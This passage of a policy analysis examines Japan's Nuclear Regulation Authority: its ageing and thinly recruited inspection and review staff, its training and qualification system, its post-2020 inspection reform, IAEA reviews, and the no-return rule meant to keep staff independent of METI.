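| 2024 | 38 | 39 | 78 |
| Total | 155 | 148 | 269 |

In five years the NRA hired 303 people and lost 269. It hired more people in 2023 and in 2024 than in any of the previous three years, but in 2024 it lost one more person than it hired. About three quarters of those who left were 60 or over. Between 2 and 13 staff under 40 left each year over the past decade. The Secretariat considers this fairly low, but it calls the departure of people in their thirties a serious blow because it has already trained them.

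The age problem is much worse among inspectors than among reviewers. Of the 178 inspection staff, 122 are 50 or older, including 62 who are at least 60. Of the 203 review staff, 78 are 50 or older and 92 are under 40. The rising civil-service retirement age gives the NRA a little more time, but it could still lose a third of its inspection staff within several years. Many of its younger reviewers, meanwhile, have had only a few years to learn how to question an operator's engineers.

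The NRA has fallen well short of its plans to expand its inspection staff. In January 2016, after the first IAEA review of the NRA, Tanaka named staffing as one of the problems the agency had to tackle, Claims Journal (2016) reported. That spring the NRA announced that it would nearly double its inspection staff of 150, according to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*. Ten years later it has 178. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but that is unlikely to explain a shortfall of about a hundred.

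The NRA is also short of future managers. Apart from officials on loan from other ministries and a few who changed track, its career-track staff include nobody who entered government between 2004 and 2013. Officials who joined in those years would normally be preparing for senior posts now. Weak management was among NISA's main faults, and this gap will make it harder for the NRA to fill its top jobs with people who have spent their careers in nuclear regulation.

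### Too few applicants

Recruitment is difficult across the government. Yamanaka compared the number of people who passed the 2025 civil-service exam for university-level technical staff with the number ministries wanted to hire. In mechanical engineering, 75 people passed for 156 planned hires, or 48 per cent. The figure was 53 per cent in digital, electrical and electronic engineering, 52 per cent in civil engineering, 43 per cent in architecture, 66 per cent in physics and 81 per cent in chemistry. These totals cover the whole government, so the NRA competes for the same few candidates with ministries that build roads or manage buildings. Some who pass take other jobs, so the real shortfall is probably larger.

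Few experienced engineers apply to work in reviews and inspection, the jobs that matter most to the regulator. Between fiscal 2023 and 2025, about 180 people a year applied for posts requiring experience. About 20 of them wanted to work in inspection and only about 9 in reviews, together 16 per cent of the total. Emergency planning attracted more applicants than the two combined. The NRA hired 18 experienced people for reviews and inspection in fiscal 2014, but only 4 in 2024 and 9 in 2025, after a jump to 14 in 2023. It had hired one in fiscal 2026 by the time of the September 2026 paper.

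With so few applicants, the NRA can't be very selective. Nine applicants may not include, for example, a specialist in how pipes and pumps vibrate during earthquakes. The Secretariat says it may lose its expertise in this field, as well as in reactor physics and nuclear fuel.

The companies the NRA regulates are also recruiting. In a survey described by the Atomic Energy Commission, only 18 per cent of nuclear companies said they could find enough staff. Yamanaka showed his audience a September 2025 Nikkei article reporting that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries planned to hire more than 200 people for its nuclear business that year, a company record. IHI, another supplier, planned to expand its nuclear workforce by more than a fifth by 2030. A revival of nuclear power therefore gives the regulator more plants to review while making it harder to hire people to review them.

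The NRA has tried to recruit more widely. It started hiring high-school leavers in fiscal 2021, and it advertises in the trade press, in local government newsletters and on posters at railway stations near nuclear plants. It also funds university courses, though students who take them don't have to join the regulator. The 2026 strategy adds online advertising and closer contact with universities and professional societies. These measures might bring in more applicants, but they can't do much about a national shortage of engineers.

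The NRA also hopes to save reviewers' time. It expects more work from modifications and replacement reactors, so it has requested 160 million yen for fiscal 2027 to study how artificial intelligence could support reviews, up from 60 million the year before. It is also building a searchable database of past review documents. These tools could save reviewers a lot of searching, but the NRA would still need people who can tell whether an operator has chosen a reasonable model.

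The IAEA raised the staffing problem again in its 2026 review. In one of its 24 recommendations, it asked the NRA for a comprehensive plan to secure enough competent staff. In another, it asked the government to support staff mobility and give the NRA more flexibility in hiring and developing people. The second matters more, because the NRA can't make those changes by itself, and the government had already accepted much the same duty under Article 6(1) in 2012.

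### Pay

Pay was the first item on the Article 6(1) list, but the NRA still recruits within the general civil-service system. In its 2026 recommendations, the National Personnel Authority set a goal of making salaries competitive with those of private companies recruiting the same people. It also proposed a new allowance for staff who must move for a posting, which could help the NRA fill its offices near the plants.

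A general increase in civil-service pay would help the NRA compete with private employers, but it would also raise salaries in every other ministry. Reviewers might still earn less than engineers at electric utilities, who also have the security of a large company and may not want to move to Tokyo. The JNES merger provides some evidence of a pay gap, because the bill included a special allowance that took JNES salaries into account. There would have been little reason for the allowance if ordinary civil-service pay had been as good. Legislators had to protect those salaries to bring the specialists in, but the protection was temporary and covered only the JNES group.

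The 2026 strategy includes measures on recruitment, training, postings, appraisal and working conditions, but nothing new on pay, which may matter most to a mid-career engineer. The omission is understandable, because the NRA doesn't control pay scales. A special scale for reviewers and inspectors with the relevant qualifications would be the most direct way for the government to carry out the first item of Article 6(1). It might cause resentment in other ministries that are short of engineers, and could attract people who care little about regulation, but neither problem seems as bad as having nine applicants a year for review jobs.

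### Hiring people who have run reactors

Yamanaka said the regulator hired experienced people because it has no plant where its staff could gain experience of running a reactor. Training can teach them how a reactor behaves, but someone who has worked shifts also knows which tests crews find awkward and which equipment they seldom use. An inspector who had worked in a control room might have thought to ask the crew of unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi when they had last used the cooling device that needed no pumps.

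Almost everyone in Japan with experience of nuclear plants gained it at a company that the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) regulates, or at one of its suppliers. The NRA therefore has to choose between inspectors who know plants well and inspectors with no ties to the industry. Its main safeguard is that permanent recruits must first resign from their companies. An official told a Diet committee in 2013 that this was a "one-way ticket", and added that the NRA made its decisions in public.

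Resigning removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which remains for the secondees CNIC criticised because they return to their employers. It does not end friendships or the habit of seeing problems as the operator does. An engineer who joins at 58 is unlikely to want another job in the industry, but one who joins at 35 may well want one, and general civil-service rules on later employment are then the main restraint. Hiring older engineers therefore better protects the NRA's independence but worsens its age problem.

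The September 2026 strategy goes further by proposing that the NRA consider posting experienced recruits, where necessary, to site offices connected with their former jobs, while taking care to avoid both cosy relations and excessive interference. A former maintenance engineer could then inspect the kind of work they used to do, possibly at the same plant. They would be hard to mislead and would know where to look for poor work, but they would also be inspecting former colleagues and perhaps their own past decisions. The strategy specifies no safeguards. The NRA could at least keep recruits away from their former plant for several years and pair them with an inspector who has never worked for the company.

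The choice is less stark in other fields. Yamanaka stressed that reviewers also need to understand geology, earthquakes, volcanoes, weather, construction and materials. Universities and public research institutes employ people with this knowledge. Before 2011 NISA had a greater shortage of tsunami specialists than of former reactor operators, and it could have hired tsunami specialists from outside the utilities. The NRA would do well to hire its earthquake and tsunami reviewers from outside the industry, and to accept the risks of hiring from operators mainly for jobs that require knowledge of how plants run.

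### Losing the memory of the accident

Many staff who played leading roles during the 2011 accident are about to retire, while a graduate who joins at 22 in 2026 was about seven when the tsunami struck. Yamanaka warned that the NRA could quickly lose the retiring staff's knowledge, awareness and sense of mission.

The NRA takes first-year staff to Fukushima Daiichi, and officials who dealt with the accident tell newly promoted section chiefs about their regret at failing to prevent it. This is more useful than another lecture on the causes, which the investigations and the courts have already described. An official who remembers accepting an operator's assurances can explain how reasonable they sounded at the time, and new reviewers need to recognise when they are being reassured in the same way.

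However, some of the habits the reform was meant to end came from the same generation. Retirement removes both people who learned their trade under METI and people who learned from the accident, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger. New graduates have no old loyalties to operators, but they also have less experience when an operator's engineer tells them they have misunderstood.

Yamanaka also said that staff under 40 lack role models, because their older colleagues came from other organisations and had different careers. In the NRA's 2025 staff survey, fewer than half agreed that they had a senior colleague they wanted to be like, that their section shared work fairly, or that it had the right number of people. Young staff who see no future at the NRA could take their training to a company that pays more, and the NRA would again depend on hiring older engineers from the industry.

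## Training and qualifying reviewers and inspectors

The NRA cannot hire enough experienced engineers to do its reviews and inspections, so it has to train people. Fox News reported that in 2016 Japan's inspectors took only a two-week course, while American inspectors had two years of training.

### The training centre

The 2012 Act called for a training centre, and the NRA opened one in March 2014, the month it absorbed JNES. In a November 2021 briefing for Fukui Prefecture, which has four nuclear plants, the NRA listed the criticisms of NISA's staff that had prompted its training. NAIIC had found that inspectors could not give TEPCO useful advice during the accident. The government committee had found that NISA's leaders could not properly answer the prime minister's questions about the reactors and the emergency laws.

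The basic curriculum in that briefing had 69 items, many of them in two versions, one for each of Japan's two main types of reactor. The subjects ranged from reactor physics, welding and volcanoes to nuclear lawsuits, ethics and how to communicate with regulated companies. A single item introduced design-basis ground motion, the equivalent calculation for tsunamis, and the stability of the ground under a plant. A recruit who takes it probably learns what an operator's earthquake calculation contains, but not how to judge whether the model behind it is reasonable or just convenient for the operator. The NRA still depends on people who studied the subject elsewhere to make that judgment.

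The centre also has simulators of reactor control rooms, which the NRA installed between 2015 and 2017. They cost about 3.2 billion yen, and the NRA budgeted another 351 million, mainly for teaching materials. Instructors can switch the touch-screen panels between four reactor designs. Trainees practise normal operation, equipment faults and severe accidents, and see how different responses change the outcome. This is a clear improvement on NISA's annual drills, which left out severe accidents. But the simulators can show only what their software models, so trainees still have to visit a plant to learn what a badly maintained valve looks like.

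According to Yamanaka, anyone seeking a review or inspection qualification must take a course on the causes of the Fukushima accident, how it unfolded and why the response was difficult. The NRA also sends all staff, including those in administrative jobs, to a site office for two weeks in their second year.

### The qualification system

On 20 July 2017 the NRA issued a directive reserving posts that need a high level of expertise for people with a formal qualification in one of five fields: nuclear inspection, safety review, safeguards inspection, emergency management and the regulation of radiation sources. The requirement applied to reviewers from April 2018, and to inspectors from the start of the new inspection system in April 2020. Each field has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. The table describes these levels for inspectors and reviewers.

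| Level | What an inspector at this level can do | Examples of posts that require it | Experience needed to sit the examination, for science and engineering graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Inspect under the direction of more senior colleagues | Operations inspector, safety reviewer | 2 years |
| Intermediate | Lead a team inspection | Senior specialist inspector, senior safety reviewer | 5 years |
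| Advanced | Coordinate inspections at headquarters or a site office | Chief operations inspector, safety regulation coordinator | 8 years |

People without a degree need 6, 9 and 12 years of experience. Time spent designing, building, repairing or running nuclear plants counts as well as time in government, so an engineer who joins from a utility can sit the examination soon afterwards. Two years in emergency management are also enough to apply for the basic inspection qualification, probably because it also covers staff who inspect a plant's security. A former Self-Defence Forces officer could therefore apply without any engineering background.

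The centre's instructors need an advanced qualification. The directive does not list division directors and department heads among those who need one, although the NRA expects managers to hold one under its career model. Morimoto and Sawada argued in 2012 that expertise mattered most among senior managers, so the NRA would do well to make the qualification a formal requirement for them.

Qualified staff must take refresher training, normally every three years, and lose the qualification if they don't complete it.

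### From recruit to inspector

An engineering graduate who joined the NRA in April 2026 and wants to inspect reactors would go through these stages:

1. The recruit visits Fukushima Daiichi in the first year and spends two weeks at a site office in the second.
2. The recruit takes the classroom course, either full time or alongside a normal job. The NRA cut the full-time version from two years to one in 2020. The part-time version was designed to take five to ten years.
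3. The NRA posts the recruit to an inspection division or site office to work under supervision. The target is six months, but this stage can take more than a year.
4. The recruit sits an oral examination, and the centre checks that they have completed both parts of the training. The NRA then grants the basic qualification and can appoint them as an inspector.

This amounts to at least 18 months of training, after which the inspector still works under someone else's direction. Promotion is likely to take much longer than the minimum periods in the directive. In Yamanaka's career model, technical staff spend at least six years in the lowest grade and seven in the next, and earn the intermediate and advanced qualifications in the grade after that. Someone who joined at 22 would reach that third grade at about 35. Even the graduates who joined in 2014 won't reach it until about 2027, so for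 now the NRA has to draw most of its team leaders from older staff and people it hired mid-career.

The third stage is supervised work, which follows the NRA's 2025 curriculum. A training team, whose instructors hold at least an intermediate qualification, agrees a schedule with the trainee. Trainee inspectors of reactor safety have 12 supervised tasks, including walking through the plant, joining a team inspection, judging how serious a fault is, writing a report and practising for an emergency. Trainees read up on the subject and do the work, then the team assesses them and sets extra work if they have not understood it well enough. Mid-career recruits can skip items they already know, but nobody can skip the one on neutrality and fairness.

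Trainee reviewers have only four supervised tasks. They help to organise a review, attend meetings with the operator, sort out the issues raised there, and help to write the assessment. These are the steps of a reviewer's ordinary job, and none is specifically about repeating an operator's calculation or tracing its figures back to the original data. A good supervisor could teach both, but the curriculum doesn't require it.

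In 2020 the NRA moved trainees' supervised work from before the basic qualification to after it. The first five trainees, who started in 2018, spent the last six months of a two-year course on supervised work. They did not have time to do it in all five fields, so at first they could qualify in only some of them. Departments also could not spare recruits for two years. Only 12 of the 73 eligible recruits got a place in the first two groups. In 2020 the NRA also halved the course and began granting all five basic qualifications based on written tests.

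This made room for 17 trainees in the third group, but it also let people qualify as inspectors without having inspected anything. The 2025 curriculum again put supervised work before qualification, which makes the qualification more meaningful but lengthens the wait for new inspectors.

The two higher levels have no course. In a January 2021 paper on the training courses, the NRA decided that staff should learn through their work. Candidates submit a record of their experience and training and take an oral examination. This is reasonable for jobs that depend on judgement, but senior staff are unlikely to notice gaps in knowledge that they share with the juniors they examine. The NRA also concluded in the paper that the centre would find it very difficult to write tests for people who wanted to skip parts of the basic course. Instead it accepts national licences, such as the one for chief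 reactor engineers, which at least gives it an outside standard.

### How many people have qualified

By 31 March 2020 the NRA had qualified 201 inspectors, 34 at the basic level, 90 at the intermediate and 77 at the advanced, according to its June 2020 status report. These were existing inspectors who did not take the full course. The NRA credited their experience and mainly taught them the new inspection system. Their training included a seminar by American instructors, an introduction to risk assessment and simulator practice. If a course was full, candidates could sit the oral examination before taking it.

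Candidates could pass, pass on condition that they took further training, or fail and train again. The status report did not give the number in each group, so it is hard to know whether the examination keeps out weak candidates or mostly confirms staff in jobs they already had.

The NRA told the Atomic Energy Commission in March 2022 that, by December 2021, about 300 people held an inspector's qualification and about 250 held a reviewer's, though one person can hold both. These totals are well above the numbers who work in inspection and reviews. The NRA therefore seems to have little trouble issuing qualifications but is short of people with long experience who want these jobs.

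### Why the NRA rebuilt its inspections

Until 2020, inspectors carried out inspections under several overlapping programmes. They checked new equipment before the operator used it, checked each reactor every 13 months, and visited every quarter to see whether the operator was following its safety programme. They used a predetermined checklist and marked each item acceptable or not. They mostly saw drawings, records and equipment through the department the operator had set up to deal with them.

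The NRA's Fukui briefing gave two objections to this way of inspecting plants besides its inflexibility. Inspectors who relied on the operator's staff to understand a plant might come to see it as the operator did. Operators might also treat a passed inspection as an official guarantee and stop looking for problems themselves.

Writing new safety standards was more urgent in 2013, so the NRA did not rebuild the inspection system then. The Diet changed the law in April 2017, and the NRA ran trials from October 2018 before starting the new system in April 2020. Operators must now carry out the required inspections themselves, and the NRA checks how well they do this and everything else they do for safety. Under free access, its inspectors can enter any part of the plant at any time and see the information they need without going through the operator's liaison staff. They can also sit in on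 the operator's meetings and question workers.

Inspectors choose what to check within an annual plan. In fiscal 2021 the plan included 162 routine checks at the Takahama plant, where two reactors were running, and 47 at Tsuruga, where none were. Of Takahama's checks, 22 were of equipment tests, 13 of fire protection and 4 of tsunami protection. An inspector decided which test to watch or which cable to follow, and the head of the site office could adjust the number of checks.

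Risk information helps inspectors choose what to check. Suppose the failure of one pump would make damage to the reactor core ten times more likely, while the failure of another would hardly matter. An inspector with time to check only one should choose the first, even if an old checklist gave them equal weight.

Operators build the risk models that inspectors use, and the NRA checks them. By November 2021 it had confirmed the basic models for the Ikata, Genkai and Ohi plants. An error in a model could lead inspectors away from a plant's weakest point, so the NRA needs people who can judge the models as well as people who can use them.

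When inspectors notice a possible fault, they ask the operator to explain it, and keep asking until they can judge whether the explanation is technically sound. If the operator can't show that it is, the inspectors record a finding. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, so inspectors have to recognise a weak explanation but don't have to prove it wrong. That may be the most useful part of the reform for a regulator that knows less than the companies it oversees.

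The NRA grades each finding at a reactor as green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. It combines these grades with performance figures from the operator to place the plant in one of five categories. A plant in the best category gets only the basic inspections, one in the next three gets extra inspections, and one in the worst is not allowed to run.

### What the NRA learned from the United States

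Much of this follows the American system. The NRA modelled its procedure for sorting minor faults from serious ones on an American one, and took its picture of an inspector's day from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission brochure. Toshiyuki Koganeya, one of the leaders of the reform from 2016, had spent a year on a staff posting at the American regulator. That regulator's page *Toshiyuki Koganeya* credits the year with shaping the Japanese programme, in which inspectors would allocate their time according to risk and judge how a plant performs rather than only whether its staff follow written procedures.

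Koganeya joined METI in 1994 and worked on energy and trade policy before moving to nuclear regulation in 2011. Because he stayed in that field, he had time to study a foreign system and then introduce it in Japan. NISA's postings of two or three years would have made that difficult.

The American approach also requires more expertise than completing a checklist, because inspectors choose what to examine and so have to know what is likely to go wrong. The United States had about 1,000 inspectors when the NRA started to adopt this approach. The NRA had far fewer and has not added many since, so it has had to rely on better training.

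### What IAEA reviewers found

In 2016, a team of 17 IAEA reviewers spent 12 days in Japan and urged the NRA to improve its inspectors' competence and the government to change the law. Their leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, said that Japan's rules stopped inspectors from moving freely around a site or responding quickly to a problem (Claims Journal, *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety*, 2016). The NRA later listed nine issues from the 2007 and 2016 missions, including free access, the use of risk information, more freedom for staff near the plants to decide on inspections, and better training.

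The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020) covers an eight-day visit by an IAEA team in January 2020 to check progress. Nuclear Engineering International listed the new inspection programme, with its greater powers, among the NRA's achievements. The team still wanted improvements in the protection of workers from radiation and in transport safety, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The new system did not start until April, so the team could judge the law, the preparations and the trials, but not how inspectors would use their powers.

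The next full mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the NRA received the report on 6 May. Eighteen experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff interviewed officials and watched inspections. The NRA's annual report for fiscal 2025 states that the team praised the agency's leadership and open decision-making, and thought other countries could copy its practice of reviewing emergency drill results together with all the operators. The team wanted the NRA to match its effort to the size of each risk more consistently, especially in licensing, and to document its management system better.

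The 2016 IAEA team was worried about what inspectors knew and what the law let them do, while the 2026 team was more worried about whether the NRA would have enough competent people in future. That suggests progress on inspections. However, IAEA missions compare a country's laws and procedures with international standards, and do not test whether a reviewer can find a mistake in an operator's calculation.

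In a discussion paper of 10 February 2026, attached to its September personnel strategy paper, the NRA acknowledged that it was not developing its staff effectively through training, qualifications and postings. It gave several reasons, including uniform training and limits on sending people to regional offices. In the strategy, it promises to keep the standard of the qualification courses but change their timing, frequency and teaching methods so that they disrupt work less. It also plans to send more young staff to the site offices, where they can learn how a plant runs from day to day.

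### Grants to universities

Since fiscal 2016 the NRA has also paid universities and technical colleges to teach subjects that a nuclear regulator needs. The budget was 450 million yen in fiscal 2025, and the government proposed 520 million for fiscal 2026. Each programme receives roughly 10 to 30 million yen a year for three to five years. The Institute of Science Tokyo gets about 30 million yen a year for five years to teach safety, security and safeguards together, according to a 2025 conference abstract by Tatsuya Taguchi of the NRA.

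A panel that includes NRA commissioners chooses which programmes to fund. Applications fell from 12 in fiscal 2021 to 4 in 2023, then rose to 19 in 2025, when the panel accepted 7. The NRA was funding 22 programmes that year. Eleven covered radiation protection, nine covered natural hazards and earthquake-resistant design, and only five covered the regulation of nuclear plants themselves (three programmes are counted in two groups). Five of the seven newest programmes deal with natural hazards, including one at Hiroshima University on active faults. This focus is sensible because Japanese universities are strong in earthquake science.

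NRA staff also lecture on these programmes, which Yamanaka considers good training for them too. The results he reported were more participants and higher student satisfaction, which don't measure how many students later joined the NRA or any other safety body. The grants are small for a national programme, and even a modest number of recruits might justify them, but so far the case for them is mostly that the subjects are useful.

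### Whether training has improved oversight

Most of what the NRA publishes about training covers courses, simulators and qualifications. The best evidence of whether the training works is what inspectors find. In fiscal 2020, the first year of the new system, the NRA recorded 27 findings, 17 on nuclear or radiation safety and 10 on security. It graded two above the lowest level, both for security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. An employee's misuse of an identity card was graded white, and the partial loss of the plant's security equipment was graded red.

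The fire protection findings are more useful for judging training, because inspectors had to know what to look for. At the Ikata and Sendai plants, cables ran exposed in trays that also held cables for safety equipment, so one fire could have damaged both. After these findings, Kansai Electric checked its own plants and found the same fault, which it had previously missed, in 105 places at two Takahama reactors and 67 places at two Ohi reactors. Inspectors also noticed smoke detectors too close to air vents, one of them 1.1 metres away when the minimum was 1.5. Inspectors find such faults by walking around a plant and looking up, which the old system left them little time to do.

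Training should not get credit for all of this, because the NRA gave its inspectors new powers, guides and training at about the same time, and the effects are hard to separate. The NRA also counted problems differently before 2020, so there is no comparable earlier total. Nor did inspectors make every finding. In 2021 the NRA recorded that the operator of the Tokai 2 plant had failed since 2011 to maintain an emergency filter properly, but the operator's internal audit had discovered the failure, which regulators had not stopped in about ten years of inspecting the plant.

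The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa cases also exposed weaknesses in the NRA. Its staff were slow to tell the commissioners about the identity card, and the inspectors based near the plants had not been inspecting security, even though they had free access. The NRA changed both practices in 2021. In March 2026 it gave TEPCO another white grade, for mishandling confidential security information, which suggests that inspectors were still scrutinizing the company but had not solved its problem.

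Good ratings are weaker evidence. For fiscal 2024 the NRA placed every nuclear facility in the best category, including Hamaoka, although an informant had told it that year that the plant's operator had manipulated earthquake data. The ratings cover how an operator runs its plant, not what it writes in an application, so the inspectors may not have made a mistake.

There is hardly any evidence of the results of training for reviewers, because the NRA grades and counts inspectors' findings but not the errors reviewers catch. It could start grading and counting those errors at little cost. It could also publish how many inspection findings began with an inspector and how many with the operator, which would be a better test of training than the number of qualified staff.

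## The no-return rule

Better training does little good if officials hold back to protect their careers. Before 2012, many of NISA's staff were METI employees on postings of two or three years, and METI's personnel managers chose their next jobs. This gave them a reason to avoid decisions METI would dislike, even if nobody at METI told them to. An official who ordered an operator to build a seawall, for example, would impose a large cost on the operator, might stop reactors that METI wanted running, and could annoy people in the energy agency who would be the official's managers a year later. If the official put off the decision, the tsunami would probably not come before the next posting.

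The no-return rule tries to remove that incentive by barring NRA Secretariat staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power.

### From seven posts to the whole staff

The government first planned a much narrower rule. *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*, a February 2012 newspaper article by Sekine, reported that it would apply to only seven senior posts out of 485. The other officials could return to METI or wherever else they had come from. The 354 METI employees then on loan to NISA would make up more than 70 per cent of the new agency's initial workforce, and METI could replace each one who returned with another.

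Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the nuclear crisis, had called in late January for a no-return rule, especially for senior officials from ministries that had promoted nuclear power. The government limited the rule to seven posts, apparently because it feared that officials would refuse to join the agency if they could not return to their ministries. The field was already less attractive because the government had decided to reduce Japan's dependence on nuclear power. Some members of the governing Democratic Party suggested that the agency hire its own staff instead, but it expected to hire only 12 people in its first year.

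A no-return rule covering only seven senior posts would have solved little of the problem. Section heads and their deputies draft the assessments and meet the operators, so a few senior officials barred from returning to METI would have depended on hundreds of subordinates who could still go back.

Japan had already tried a rule limited to senior officials. When the financial regulator separated from the Finance Ministry in 1998, officials at director-general level and above were not supposed to return to the ministry. According to Sekine, a 2009 personnel reshuffle effectively broke the rule by sending a senior official back. This is a single case, but a discouraging one, because the government could bypass the rule with an appointment, without repealing it or arguing against it in public.

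The Diet went much further in June 2012. Supplementary Article 6(2) of the Act that created the NRA forbids transferring any Secretariat official, senior or not, to an administrative body responsible for promoting the use of nuclear energy. For the first five years, until September 2017, an official could still transfer if there was a particularly unavoidable reason, taking into account the official's motivation and aptitude.

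| Version | Staff covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial regulator, 1998 | Director-general level and above | A senior official returned in 2009 |
| Government plan for nuclear regulation, February 2012 | Seven senior posts of 485 | |
| Act of June 2012 | All Secretariat staff | Unavoidable cases until September 2017 |
| NAIIC's recommendation, July 2012 | All staff, from the start | None |

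The five-year exception made some sense. Most of the first staff had joined METI, and the reorganisation moved them into nuclear regulation without their having chosen it as a lifelong career. Keeping many people who wanted to leave would have weakened the regulator. But "motivation and aptitude" is loose wording, and an official who wanted to return to METI could easily show a lack of motivation to stay.

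Committees in both houses passed resolutions on how to apply the rule. The lower house environment committee asked the government to follow the rule's purpose as far as possible even during the five years, because the Act applied it to all staff. It also wanted ministries to set aside enough new civil-service recruits for the Secretariat, which would have reduced the need for officials on loan. The upper house committee was more worried about the staff. On the day the Act passed, it asked the NRA to apply the rule in a way that would not damage officials' motivation and would help the NRA find and train people.

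The two requests can conflict. Under the lower house's resolution, an administrator who regretted the move and asked to leave in 2014 should probably have stayed, but the upper house's resolution gave the NRA a reason to let them go. Neither resolution has the force of law, so the Secretariat's managers decided each case.

### Which bodies count

The Act does not name the bodies that promote nuclear power. In September 2015, three years into the five-year exception, Shimizu, then head of the Secretariat, told the government's review team that the NRA still had to clarify which bodies the rule covered. The review team's draft final report made the same point, although the team had counted the rule among the issues the government had largely dealt with. Without that clarification, personnel managers had to decide for themselves whether an office in METI or the education and science ministry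 was a promoter.

The NRA adopted a policy later that month that specified the bodies, according to the Cabinet Office. The publication requirement of January 2023 is the clearest guide to the rule's scope, because the commissioners applied that requirement to the offices covered by the no-return rule. Those are METI's nuclear divisions and the nuclear sections of the education and science ministry and the Cabinet Office.

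The rule therefore covers offices within ministries, not whole ministries. An official who leaves the NRA for METI's trade or industry departments returns to the same employer and personnel managers without entering a nuclear division. If the rule allows such a move, it weakens the career incentive only a little, since METI can still reward or punish the official.

The list leaves out the Environment Ministry, which is reasonable because the NRA is administratively part of that ministry and the ministry does not promote nuclear power. The Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit also exchanges staff with the NRA, which helps both prepare for accidents.

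An official could also get around the rule through an office it doesn't cover, for example by leaving the NRA for the Environment Ministry, spending a year there and then moving to the energy agency. Shimizu said in 2015 that the NRA needed to settle this. The Cabinet Office's summary of the policy adopted that month mentions only the naming of the bodies. A ban on direct transfers alone would be easy to avoid, and a waiting period of, say, five years after leaving the NRA would prevent this.

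Article 6(2) also restricts only moves out of the Secretariat. METI officials can still join it, as long as they don't go on to a promoting body afterwards. The government has not wanted to stop arrivals from other ministries because the Secretariat is short of experienced administrators. The review team thought some officials from elsewhere in government should build up experience at the NRA and stay. That would have been a sensible way to extend the spirit of the rule, but the team left it to the ministries' personnel managers.

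A separate paragraph, Article 6(3), deals with officials who resign or retire and then take jobs that would arouse suspicion. In its 2014 review, the Cabinet Secretariat said the government was complying by strictly applying the re-employment rules that cover all civil servants. The government had also let inspectors and other specialists retire later and offered to rehire retired staff who wanted to keep working, which gave both groups less reason to look for jobs in the industry.

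A case that the NRA disclosed in December 2017 illustrates what the general rules prohibit. A researcher on a two-year loan from a national research institute was due to return there, and the institute told the researcher to apply for a full-time post before the loan ended. The NRA cautioned the researcher because applying broke the limits on job-seeking by serving officials. The return itself was legal, and the NRA and the institute had already agreed on it.

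### How many officials have gone back

The Cabinet Office's yearly account of the response to NAIIC gives the number of recruits, staff and vacant posts up to fiscal 2020, but not how many officials used the exception before September 2017 or how many have moved to other ministries since. There should have been no direct transfers to promoting bodies since then, because the Act allows none. Figures on transfers to other METI offices, and on later moves from there, would be more informative.

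In one early return that became public, the NRA sent Tetsuo Nayuki back to the education and science ministry in February 2013 after he leaked the Tsuruga draft to the plant's operator. Whether this counted as a transfer to a body that promotes nuclear power depended on which office he joined, and the NRA had not yet decided which offices counted. Sending him back as a punishment also fit awkwardly with a rule meant to keep people at the regulator.

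Without figures, it is impossible to judge whether personnel managers followed the lower house's request during the first five years. The NRA records courtesy calls of less than five minutes on its website, so it could certainly publish a yearly count of where departing staff go and where they are working a few years later.

### Former METI officials at the top

More is known about where the Secretariat's staff came from. In slides for an April 2023 press conference, CNIC calculated how many had come from METI, using a government answer to a question from Kiyomi Tsujimoto, a member of the upper house. Former METI officials made up 16 per cent of all staff, but 47 per cent of senior officials, seven of the top eight and all of the top five. They had held all five top posts since July 2022, for the first time in the Secretariat's ten years.

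CNIC regards this as a sign that the separation of regulation from promotion has become hollow. But METI's share of the staff has fallen a lot. At 16 per cent of a little over 1,000 people, it amounts to about 170, roughly half the number of METI employees the government had expected to supply in 2012. The merger with JNES diluted METI's share, and retirements and outside hiring reduced it further.

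The no-return rule itself may help to explain why the top five were all from METI. Officials who moved to the NRA in 2012 and could not return to nuclear policy had a good reason to stay and seek promotion. By 2022 they had the seniority for the top posts, while the first graduates the NRA hired were still in their thirties or younger and JNES analysts had built technical rather than administrative careers. Former METI officials could therefore have filled the top posts even if the NRA did not favour them.

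They also had less to gain from METI than NISA's managers did, because they were close to the end of their careers and the Act barred them from its nuclear divisions. But the no-return rule does not undo the effects of starting a career with fifteen or twenty years at a ministry. People who did so keep friends there, know how its bills are made, and may find its requests more reasonable than an outsider would.

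### The 2022 meetings on reactor lifetimes

The closeness of the two bodies became a public issue when the government decided to change the 40-year limit on reactor lifetimes. The limit was in the reactor law, which the NRA administers, and the government had presented it as a safety measure in 2012. CNIC's analysis quotes the government's explanation that equipment becomes riskier with age, and that reviewers had often assumed 40 years of use when they assessed neutron radiation damage to a reactor.

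In July 2020, the NRA's commission took a different view, holding that its job was to set safety standards and check whether each plant met them. It saw how long society should use reactors as a question of energy policy. In its view, the 40-year mark only fixed the date for a safety assessment. The NRA Secretariat restated this position in 2023.

American practice gives the NRA some support. The American regulator says economic and antitrust considerations, not technical limits, determined its original 40-year licence term. But this does not settle what the Diet intended in 2012, when the Japanese government gave safety as its reason.

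METI's energy agency wanted to move the limit into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers. This would let the ministry decide how long reactors could run, while the NRA would still check old ones. CNIC lists seven meetings on the subject between the energy agency and Secretariat staff from 28 July to 28 September 2022. The commission first took up the matter in public on 5 October.

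At the meeting on 28 July the energy agency told the Secretariat that METI had begun work on a bill to amend several laws together, including the reactor law. The agency handed over a sketch in which the lifetime limit moved to METI's law and the rules on ageing stayed with the NRA. On 19 August it supplied draft clauses, which already included extra running time for reactors that had been shut down for unavoidable reasons such as unforeseeable changes in society. Three days later the Secretariat's officials objected that part of the draft dealt with matters for the commission to decide.

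On 23 August the head of the Secretariat and other senior officials met to discuss three options for the law. All three separated the lifetime limit from the ageing rules, as the energy agency had suggested. A Secretariat official later said that the meeting hardly discussed the options and the managers told staff to think further.

On 29 August a member of the Secretariat's legal office drew a diagram of the planned changes for the Environment Ministry. It showed METI leading the bill and set out details of a new system for regulating old reactors, which the commissioners had not discussed. CNIC received a copy from an insider and published it on 21 December. Six days later, the Secretariat confirmed that the document was genuine and that the meetings had taken place.

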